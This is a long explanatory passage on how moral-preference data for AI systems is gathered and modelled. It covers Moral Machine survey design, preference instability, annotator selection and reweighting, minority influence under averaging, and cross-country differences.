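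The choice of options also affects reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count, which depends on which options the survey compares. How strongly people prefer an option affects its rank only through how often they choose it over the others. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chatbot for college applicants learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The poorer students need the information badly, but a click from one of them counts no more than a click from a wealthier student.

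### Cases unlike those in the survey

A model trained on the table above could make the same mistake as the AMCE. A logistic model with one weight for gender and one for legality, fitted to the four situations, predicts a 56% chance of saving the woman when both people are crossing legally, but the real share is 40%. If a system using this model handled only such cases, it would save the woman every time, against the wishes of 60% of the population. A more flexible model could learn the correct share if the survey included enough of these cases.

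*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the study by Agrawal and colleagues, added six features for the type of dilemma to the simple fixed-value model. This raised the model's accuracy on the Moral Machine data to 77.1%, nearly matching the neural network. The improvement suggests that a character's value depends partly on the contrast between the two groups. When the groups differ in age, for example, being a child counts for more or less than the child's fixed value would imply. But because the site mostly presents one contrast at a time, the model has far fewer relevant answers to learn from when a real case combines several, such as two elderly doctors against one homeless teenager.

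Reweighting cannot correct for cases that the site never showed, because nobody answered them. In every Moral Machine dilemma, the characters in one group are certain to die, and the car can identify them without error. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They also noted that cars will more often have to divide a risk of harm between people than choose who dies.

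Suppose a car can either expose a child to a 10% risk of death or an elderly person to a 30% risk, and its sensors are only 80% sure that the child is a child. The networks trained on the site's data have no input for either kind of uncertainty. Developers could multiply each person's learned value by the probability of death, but that would assume that a 10% risk to one person is a tenth as bad as that person's certain death, a moral judgment the site's users were never asked to make.

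## What if respondents have no settled preference to report?

Splitting an answer into a preference u and a design effect d assumes that the respondent had a preference before seeing the question. If they had none, even a neutral survey cannot uncover one, and a model trained on the answers learns something other than people's values.

### Slips, non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Suppose a Moral Machine visitor sees the same dilemma twice and chooses differently. One answer may be a slip, meaning the visitor had a preference but clicked on the wrong picture. Or the visitor may never have considered whether a doctor's life should count for more than a homeless person's, and clicked on something to reach the next screen. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. A third possibility is that the visitor worked out an answer on the spot, and noticed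 the child the first time and the red light the second. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It reflects things the visitor cares about, but depends on which of them came to mind.

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse suggested that some people held firm opinions and most of the others answered more or less at random. If a share s has a firm opinion and everyone else flips a coin, then

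s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.65

and s is only 0.30. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which re-examined the same surveys, rejected the conclusion that so few Americans had real attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary over time without the attitude being absent.

The idea that preferences are constructed draws on experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings (Slovic, 1995, *The construction of preference*). For example, people may choose A over B directly but score B higher on a numerical scale. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 participants that which of two actions people judged morally better could also depend on how they were asked. A dataset of paired choices, like the Moral Machine's, could therefore rank the same options differently from a dataset of slider ratings, like PRISM, and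 there may be no underlying ranking to show which one is distorted.

### The same kidney decisions for two weeks

Most moral datasets contain one answer per person per question, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants 60 choices between two kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second, larger study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 82 people for the second study and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

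A person's stability was the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on three easy cases, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

These percentages make the answers look more consistent than they are. The lowest possible score is 50%, and a person who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

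Misclicks explain few of the inconsistent answers. They should also happen on easy cases, where minority answers made up 1% or less. The second study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated cases they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer. On one controversial case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

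Pure non-attitudes don't fit the results well either, since most participants seem to have had at least a leaning. On one controversial case, 20 participants chose the same patient every time, and another 20 did so in 80 to 99% of their answers. A person choosing at random over 20 repeats would pick the same patient at least 80% of the time only about once in 85 attempts.

The best-supported explanation is that people waver when a decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that, on the controversial cases, stability rose with the gap between the model's scores for the two patients (a rank correlation of 0.54). Some of this correlation is built in, because the answers used to fit the model included those to the repeated cases, and wavering on a case pulls its two scores together. If this explanation is right, training a model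 is harder because close cases, which carry the most information about where a person's preference tips from one patient to the other, are also where a single answer is least reliable.

Respondents can also waver when they have a settled view. A person who considers two patients equally deserving may pick either one on a given day.

Pooling the answers hides these differences. On one controversial case, 52.9% of all answers went to the first patient, which gives log-odds of about 0.12. That figure could come from people with firm but divided views, or from people who each flipped a slightly uneven coin. A model trained on the pooled answers would learn the same number in either case. Only the repeats show that this group, with an average stability of 86.4%, was closer to firm division.

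### A simulated person who never wavers

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the same person's answers from different days would agree. For each participant, they trained a separate random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) on each session. Each forest predicted the choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two forests from the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs on average.

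Two forests trained on the same person's answers would differ somewhat even if the person never wavered, because each forest learned from about 60 answers and each session contained mostly new patients. Disagreement on a fifth of the pairs therefore does not show that people changed their minds about that many. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated someone who follows a fixed list of rules. This person gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. If the patients are tied, it goes to the one with more elderly dependents, then to the one who would gain more years of life, and so on. The researchers applied these rules to the same pairs that real participants had seen. Forests trained on the results agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

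So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement can arise without any inconsistency, which leaves nine that may come from the participants. Even that nine depends on the choice of rules, because a person who consistently follows a rule that is harder to learn from 60 examples would also score below 88.6%. The researchers conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but unchanging priorities with some randomness on close calls could also lower the agreement.

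Forests trained on different people's answers agreed on 73.4% of pairs, and the researchers were surprised that this was only about six points lower than the agreement between forests trained on separate sessions from the same person. But the forests for different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, so random error caused less disagreement between them. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been larger.

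These results matter most for systems that imitate one person. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted each visitor's model to about 14 answers, usually from a single sitting, so they could not distinguish a lasting priority from one the visitor held only that day. It is uncertain how far the kidney figures apply to other moral questions. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no personal stake in the decisions.

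### Changes of mind, with and without reasons

A changed answer isn't a defect if the respondent reconsidered and found a better one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tried to find out how often this happens. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they answered the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed, so order effects and rewording can't explain the changes in their answers.

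Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, with an average of 14%. These reversals covered 3.6 points on average, so most were not small movements around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one answer, but only about one in 20 reversed three or more, so most people who changed sides did so on only one or two dilemmas.

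Few of the changes seem to have come from reflection. If people had found good reasons to switch, their new answers should have lasted. But when 241 of them answered a third time, those who had already changed an answer were more likely to change again. About 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. (Self-reports of this kind are not very reliable, as the researchers acknowledge.)

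Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality, so the strangeness of the dilemmas does not appear to cause the instability either.

The consequences depend on how the answers are used. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* calculates that a study that classifies people by a single dilemma would classify about one in seven differently a week later. A model of the whole population is less affected, provided as many people switch in one direction as the other.

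People can change their answers within a single interview. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 20 people explained their kidney decisions aloud. The decisions included two pairs of patients on which Boerstler's participants had often wavered. While giving their reasons, four people changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not count, then decided that they might indicate quality of life. Six were unsure about their decisions. Some wanted more information about the patients, and people who fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days may give different answers.

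The interviews also showed that answers can look inconsistent simply because the model has the wrong form. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. This person's answers follow a clear rule, but they will look erratic under a model that gives a fixed weight to each additional dependent.

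Preferences that people construct while answering can still have value, because someone who has just talked through a decision may have a better-considered view than someone who clicked in five seconds. But the interviews took place only once, so they can't show whether the revised opinions lasted.

### Inconsistent ratings in chatbot datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problems in data about chatbots. They searched PRISM for people who had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and found 44 cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

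The researchers judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Four suggested confusion or inattention, such as a middling score for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These counts are not rates, because the search selected only inconsistent ratings. The sorting also relied on the researchers' view of which topics people could have preferences about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they assumed nobody has real preferences about a greeting. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political values, and they classed none of those as non-attitudes, so PRISM provides little evidence of non-attitudes on moral questions.

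PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for similar ones. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Only seven pairs of prompts passed their threshold of 0.70. Some pairs contained clearly different requests, such as how to win the trust of children under 12 and how to win the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. One researcher judged three of the seven pairs equivalent.

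On those three pairs, a person's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart on the 100-point scale in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, and within 15 points of each other in 70.8%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm rating of each | People who differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
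| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The averages matter as much as the 16.7%. For the app prompts, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two versions, but the changes went in both directions and the average moved by only about one point, so they would have little effect on a model trained on average ratings. For the reactor prompts, the average changed by 15 points, and adding more annotators would not remove that difference.

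So the evidence for such a shift comes from a single pair of prompts, which may not be equivalent. In one, the user asks how to override the controls while "ignoring alarms", and in the other, the user asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some annotators may have thought the first more obviously malicious. Because nobody rated the same prompt twice, the 16.7% also combines any effect of wording with the ordinary variation in where people leave a slider.

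### Removing inconsistent annotators

If some annotators have no stable preferences, a natural remedy is to remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

To rank the annotators, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

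inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that someone gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. It doesn't show whether they would rate the same prompt the same way twice. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about self-injury at 90, while another gives 20 to a question about keeping dangerous objects away from a relative and 90 to a request for methods. If their ratings vary equally overall, the second annotator gets the higher ratio, though both might repeat every rating exactly a week later. Filtering by this ratio can therefore remove people who draw finer distinctions, and it may favour those who regard a whole subject as dangerous. That could explain part of the 13-point difference.

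The count of changed verdicts is also hard to interpret. It comes from simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded a verdict of "harmful" when most of their ratings were above 50. Compared with sampling from all annotators, sampling only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and sampling only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% may combine these counts, since 17 of the 150 prompts is about 11% and the two counts together are about 19%. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some close verdicts, and without a comparison to that, it is unclear how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

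Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting improves a reward model. Their results show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the filtered labels are closer to what people value. Screening annotators in advance looks unpromising, since age, education, politics and the other traits tested explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

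### When a noise model is enough

Some modellers would reply that existing methods can already handle inconsistent people. A random-utility model, such as Bradley-Terry, treats each answer as the result of a fixed difference in value plus a random shift. If someone chooses patient A on three days out of four, the model assigns log-odds of 1.1, which is a fair description of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences.

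A model can also estimate how reliable each annotator is:

P(annotator i chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kᵢ × score difference))

Someone who answers at random gets a k near zero, so their answers have little influence on the scores. Suppose 70% of annotators have a view and choose option A 80% of the time, while the other 30% flip a coin. A then gets 71% of the votes, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns log-odds of 0.90 instead of the 1.39 that matches the annotators with a view. With enough answers from each person, a model that includes k can identify the coin-flippers and recover a value close to 1.39.

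This works when the random shifts are unrelated to the options or the page and each person answers many questions. It can fail when people without a view all follow the same cue. Suppose the 70% with a view choose A 65% of the time, the page always lists B first, and the remaining 30% always take the first option. A then gets 45.5% of the votes and loses. The people following the cue never contradict themselves, so the model may assign them the highest reliability. Counterbalancing the order and recording it would expose them, but asking them again on the same page would not.

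## Who answered, and whose views does the model learn?

The Moral Machine data would describe only the people who visited the site, even if every visitor had accurately reported a settled preference. The site relied on going viral, and anyone curious could take part.

### The visitors

Users who finished a session could fill in an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 492,921 people who gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, roughly a fifth of all visitors. About 70% of respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Rahwan (2018) reports 27% women in a larger group of 586,000 in *Reporting Summary*, a form published alongside the main article. Nobody knows the age or gender of the other visitors, but their choices in the dilemmas were similar to respondents' choices.

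A skewed sample distorts a result only if the over-represented people answer differently. With two groups, the error is

error = (men's share of the sample − men's share of the population) × (men's answer − women's answer)

Suppose 60% of men and 70% of women choose an option. A sample that is 70% male gives

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% = 63%

while a population with equal numbers of men and women gives 65%. The error is 0.2 × (−10), or two points too low. In log-odds it is about 0.09, less than half the shift of 0.2 that an average framing effect would cause.

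The measured differences between groups of Moral Machine users are smaller still. Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of each of six user characteristics while holding the others constant, and every effect was below 0.1. Men's probability of sparing female characters was about 0.06 lower than women's, so giving the sexes equal weight would raise the share of choices that spare women by only about one percentage point. Religious users were somewhat more likely to spare humans over pets. When the researchers compared opposite groups, such as the most and least religious quarters of users, all nine preferences had the same direction in both groups. A different mix of these groups would therefore probably change the size of a preference but not its direction.

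### Reweighting the sample

Post-stratification corrects a sample by dividing people into cells, such as women aged 25 to 34, and weighting each cell to match its share of the population. In the example above, each man gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and each woman a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67, which turns the 63% into 65%. The weighting reduces precision, so 100 people weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as one from 84 people in a balanced sample.

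Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data with about 15 million records. They divided people into 300 cells by age (six levels), gender (two), income (five) and education (five). They dropped the 20 cells with no respondents, which held less than 4% of the census sample, and weighted each respondent in the other 280 by the cell's share of the census divided by its share of the Moral Machine data. Most preferences barely changed. The exception was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine.

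This is good evidence that the skew in these four characteristics did not produce the strong preferences, at least in the United States. But the census data did not cover religion or politics, so the check could not correct for them. It also relied on the assumption that visitors to the site would answer like non-visitors in the same cell.

If that assumption is wrong, reweighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose 60% of male visitors and 70% of female visitors choose the option, as above, but only half of all men and half of all women would. The raw result of 63% is then 13 points too high, and post-stratification raises it to 65%, which is 15 points too high. A young woman who seeks out a website about self-driving cars may differ from other young women in the attitudes the site measures, and giving her answers more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

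A more elaborate version, multilevel regression with post-stratification, helps when cells are small. It first fits a model that predicts the answer in each cell, then averages the predictions using the cells' shares of the population. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes how the model shares information between cells, which statisticians call partial pooling. A simplified version of the estimate for one cell is

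estimate = (n × cell's own average + k × model's prediction) / (n + k)

where n is the number of respondents in the cell and k is larger when similar cells tend to agree. Suppose all four people in a cell choose an option, the model predicts 65% from similar cells, and k is 16. The estimate is 72% instead of 100%. If the cell had 400 people and 90% of them chose the option, the estimate would be 89%, because the cell's own data would outweigh the prediction. The method can also estimate answers for empty cells, like the 20 that Awad and colleagues had to drop.

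But the method needs to know how many people have each combination of characteristics, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) notes that census offices often publish only separate totals, such as one table for age and another for education. The choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of model, according to research cited in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025). The method also assumes that, among people with the same combination of characteristics, whether someone takes part is unrelated to how they would answer. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls this assumption non-testable, because the survey has no answers from people who didn't take part.

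### Do the visitors resemble future customers?

Awad and colleagues did not use post-stratification for their main results. They argued instead that the sample may represent a "population of interest" made up of internet users who like technology, have probably thought about self-driving cars and are likely to adopt them first. They also considered their sample less biased than typical samples in psychology experiments.

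The claim about early adopters has some support. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints an earlier study by three members of the Moral Machine team, in which younger participants and men were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars. Those participants were Americans recruited online, so they may not be representative either. The finding shows that the Moral Machine sample is skewed in the same direction as interest in the cars, but doesn't show that the two skews are the same size. Awad and colleagues conceded that it would be hard to verify that women make up 28% of the population of interest.

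A larger problem is that the cars could also kill other road users, who may want different things than early adopters do. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research by members of the same team, in which nearly 2,000 participants thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally but would rather buy one that put the occupants first. A sample of likely buyers is therefore a reasonable guide to demand for the cars, but a poor guide to what everyone else on the road would accept. Post-stratification noticeably changed only one preference, which was also about passengers and pedestrians.

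### What averaging does to a minority

A model trained on the pooled answers gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the answers. Developers could reweight the training data, but only the answers from the minority of visitors who took the survey. Even a perfectly representative sample can leave a minority group with less influence than its share of the population, depending on how the system combines people's preferences.

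In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the method used by Noothigattu and colleagues, which averages everyone's weights into a single list. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same preferences. Suppose 80% of people care only about the number of lives and 20% care only about who is crossing legally. The averaged weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When the two considerations conflict, the method picks the minority's choice only if the difference in lawfulness is more than four times the difference in numbers. If the differences vary at random, with no direction favoured, this happens in 15.6% of disputes, which is less than the minority's 20% share of the population.

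To generalise the example, one can draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is θ, the groups disagree in θ/180° of all cases. Averaging produces an arrow at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and α is the minority's share of the population. The minority then wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputes. For a minority of 20%, the results are:

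| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83.3% | 6.0% |

Averaging hurts a minority most when its views differ most from the majority's. The table suggests that averaging adds little to the problem of unequal numbers for the men and women who used the Moral Machine, because their answers were similar. It would matter more for a small religious or cultural group with very different priorities.

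Averaging can also be judged against standards other than proportional influence. If people voted on each dispute separately, the minority in this example would never win, so it does better under averaging than under majority rule. Feffer and colleagues also considered choosing one person at random and applying that person's weights. The minority would then win exactly 20% of disputes in the long run, but the outcomes would depend heavily on chance.

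They also found a problem if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. The majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence, and whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a website have little reason to misreport, but they might if a government announced that the results would become policy.

Real groups are not unanimous. Feffer and colleagues gave everyone's weights the same overall size, but in the model Noothigattu and colleagues fitted, people who answer more consistently have larger weights and therefore more influence on the average.

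Reward models combine preferences less visibly, because developers usually train one model on everyone's comparisons. Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that the Borda count implicit in this training can also give minorities too little weight.

### Whose judgments did Delphi match?

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured whose views are reflected in the answers of Delphi, a model trained on text. The researchers selected 300 situations from Social Chemistry, the largest source of Delphi's training data, favouring controversial ones. They asked 612 volunteers from many countries to rate how acceptable each situation was, then calculated the correlation between each demographic group's average ratings and Delphi's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

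Delphi's judgments correlated most strongly with those of college-educated people among education levels (0.66) and people in their twenties among age groups (0.66). The correlation was 0.61 for white participants and 0.50 for Black participants. Among groups based on the country where people had lived longest, the correlation was highest for the Baltic states (0.72), followed by English-speaking countries (0.61), and lowest for Latin America (0.41).

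This pattern fits the complaint, repeated in *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), that the crowd workers behind Delphi's data were disproportionately white and young. But the number of ratings from each group may explain part of it. Averaging more ratings reduces random error, which can strengthen the average's correlation with any other measure. English speakers supplied 8,289 ratings, about 28 per situation, while Latin Americans supplied 281, fewer than one per situation. All the groups with more than 3,000 ratings had correlations between 0.60 and 0.66, whereas those with 650 to 2,200 ratings ranged from 0.51 to 0.57. The Baltic result, from only 140 ratings, shows that the number of ratings is not the whole explanation, but that result is also one of the least certain.

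Santy and colleagues observed that a dataset's labels tend to match the judgments of people similar to its annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly white, college-educated American women in their thirties. Its labels correlated strongly with the ratings of white, college-educated and female volunteers, but less with those of people in their thirties (0.66) than with those of people in their twenties (0.74), who had supplied more than four times as many ratings. To tell whether the correlations reflect shared demographics or the number of ratings, researchers would have to compare groups with equal numbers of ratings.

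### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined a similar issue in seven openly available reward models, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It converted the models' scores for each question's possible answers into percentages, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to several options, and measured how far these percentages differed from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

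How well a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. In a separate comparison with PRISM participants, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the rankings of groups from best to worst matched were largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between two models. Agreement was very high for income groups (0.91) and low for ethnic groups (0.30). The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, whereas Delphi best matched a college-educated group.

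Some of this agreement could come from the method. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the formula turns them into nearly equal percentages, which will resemble the responses of any evenly divided group. Several such models would then rank the groups alike even if they favoured different answers. The study also did not trace the rankings to the people who labelled the training data, so the rankings may come from the language models on which the reward models were built.

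Elle also found stereotypes in the reward models, but different models had different ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models, examined five closely, and found that the direction of bias varied. The model that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another, so a developer can't assume that a reward model is free of a bias just because it passed one test.

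### Training on a representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained language models on different selections of PRISM's participants to test how the choice of annotators changes a model, an effect that comparing a finished model with demographic groups does not show. The researchers used sortition, a lottery with quotas borrowed from citizens' assemblies, to select a panel of 145 people. The panel matched the US adult population on gender, age, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, to within 10% of each target.

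They trained one version of each model only on the panel's preferences, a second on everybody's preferences, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn for the panel, and a third on the full pool without these weights. They then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a separate, representative group of Americans had drawn up. The panel version matched the principles best, followed by the weighted version and then the unweighted one. The differences grew with model size, from one billion to eight billion parameters.

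This is direct evidence that the choice of annotators affects a trained model, and that reweighting can bring the model closer to a target population. It is harder to explain why the panel outperformed the weighted version. Sana and colleagues proved that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so better demographic balance cannot explain the difference. The main experiments used only one panel, so these 145 people may have produced a better result by chance. The quotas also didn't cover nationality, so the panel included people from other countries who stood in for Americans of the same age, religion and education.

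### A model for each annotator

Two people of the same age, sex and education can disagree about a moral question. Some researchers therefore model individual annotators instead of groups. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral themes, such as care and fairness. For each theme, an annotator could mark a virtue, a vice or neither. The researchers gave a standard language model an extra layer that adjusts its predictions to each annotator.

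The added layer raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed labels and false alarms, from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The gain was largest for purity (56.3 to 72.9) and smallest for fairness (69.7 to 74.9). Disagreement between annotators was therefore partly predictable, but a model trained on one pooled label per tweet would have treated it as noise.

But annotators can differ predictably without differing in their values. A simpler version of the layer had only three numbers per annotator, one for each possible label, and still raised the score to 66.8. Replacing the learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well. Someone who rarely marks a tweet as moral may have a narrow view of morality or may just be cautious about applying labels, and the model predicts their answers equally well in either case.

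The full version did worse than an ordinary model at predicting the pooled label, partly because it had to guess how annotators would judge tweets on topics they had never seen. It also can't predict the judgments of anyone outside the original 23 annotators. The researchers had no demographic data on their annotators, but they cite a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, which found that such models gained mostly from learning about individuals rather than demographic groups. If that holds for moral questions in general, a sample can match the census on every characteristic and still misrepresent the population's views.

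Freedman proposes a way to use individual reward models without merging them into one. Each person's model is a different mixture of a few shared ones, so modeling a new person takes only a handful of comparisons. When a chatbot has several possible answers, a jury of these personal models ranks them and a voting rule picks the winner. In a proof of concept with simulated people from three historical periods, the voting rule and the makeup of the jury could substantially change the outcome. Developers who use this method can see whose preferences decided an answer, but they still have to choose the jurors.

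## Do differences between countries reflect morals or measurement?

In the Moral Machine data, visitors from Japan chose to save the larger group less often than visitors from the United States did. Visitors from the two countries may hold different moral views. They may also differ in number, in how they found the site, or in how they understood the dilemmas. A developer who wants to train a model for each country needs to know which of these explanations is right.

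### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues located visitors by their IP addresses and kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. They calculated all nine AMCEs for each one, then standardised the results by turning every AMCE into a z-score:

z = (country's AMCE − average across countries) / standard deviation across countries

The researchers grouped the countries using hierarchical clustering, which starts with 130 groups of one country each. At every step, it merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. The result is a tree with three main branches, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern.

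The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and several current or former French territories. Later studies have reused these clusters. For example, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) links languages to the clusters to test language models.

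The preferences for young and for high-status characters were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit characters. Western countries had the strongest preference for letting the car stay on course. The clusters hardly differed in their preferences between lawful and unlawful characters or between pedestrians and passengers.

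Hierarchical clustering produces a tree even from random numbers, so the groups need support from outside the data. Awad and colleagues cut their tree into nine branches and compared these with the nine groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a widely used chart of the world's cultures. Labelling each branch with its most common cultural group gives the right label for 59% of countries, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. The match is still loose, since one branch includes Brazil, Russia and Poland, and another contains only Kenya.

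The researchers also measured how much each country's nine preferences differed from those of the United States. This difference had a rank correlation of 0.49 with cultural distance from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, and 0.58 with genetic distance, which reflects how long ago populations separated. Some of the nine preferences also varied with national characteristics. For example, visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law had a stronger preference for sparing people who crossed legally.

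### Noise in the small countries

The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. A session has two gender dilemmas, so 100 people who each complete one session make 200 choices about gender. If a share p of these choices spare women, the AMCE is 2p − 1, and its standard error when p is near one half is

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

This standard error is larger than the entire worldwide effect of inaction, 0.06. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.14, so a country whose people share the worldwide gender preference of 0.12 could have an estimate anywhere from −0.02 to 0.26. The published country values run from about 0 to 0.3, so among countries this small, chance alone could produce most of that range. For the country with 448,125 respondents, the standard error is about 0.001.

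The precision of the other dimensions depends on how many dilemmas test them. Every dilemma offers a choice between staying and swerving, so 100 sessions give 1,300 choices and a standard error of 0.028 for inaction. But the country values for inaction span only about 0.09. The social status estimate uses fewer choices than the gender estimate because the main analysis leaves out status dilemmas that include a doctor, a criminal or a pregnant woman.

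Standardising can make small differences look large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the standard deviation across countries is 0.02 for inaction and 0.08 for humans over pets. Two countries that are two standard deviations apart would differ by 0.04 on inaction, or two choices in 100, but by eight choices in 100 on pets. The clustering gives both gaps the same weight. Standardising keeps the dimensions with the widest range from dominating the result, but it also enlarges errors. With these figures, a standard error of 0.028 on inaction becomes 1.4 standard deviations.

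The project's public map uses a different rescaling with a similar effect. It gives 0.00 to the country with the weakest preference and 1.00 to the one with the strongest. For saving more lives, Japan scores 0.00, China 0.21, Mexico 0.53 and the United States 0.68. The raw AMCEs on this dimension run from about 0.40 to 0.60, so Japanese visitors saved the larger group about 70 times in 100 and Americans about 77 times, though a reader could take Japan's 0.00 to mean indifference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the rescaled scores to measure how strong each country's preferences are.

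Noise also affects the correlation of 0.49. If each of a country's nine z-scores has an error of size e, a country identical to the United States will typically appear to be about 3e away from it, because

√(9 × e²) = 3e

Countries with few visitors therefore look more distant than they are. If culturally distant countries also tended to send fewer visitors, noise would create part of the correlation. But random errors in the country scores also weaken any real correlation. Repeating the calculation with only the countries with many visitors would show which effect is stronger.

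### Trolley problems in 42 countries

A second dataset, from the same website's "Classic" mode, shows how to separate chance from real variation. This mode presented three trolley cases: Switch, Push and an intermediate case called Loop. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the body of the one person on that track stops it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

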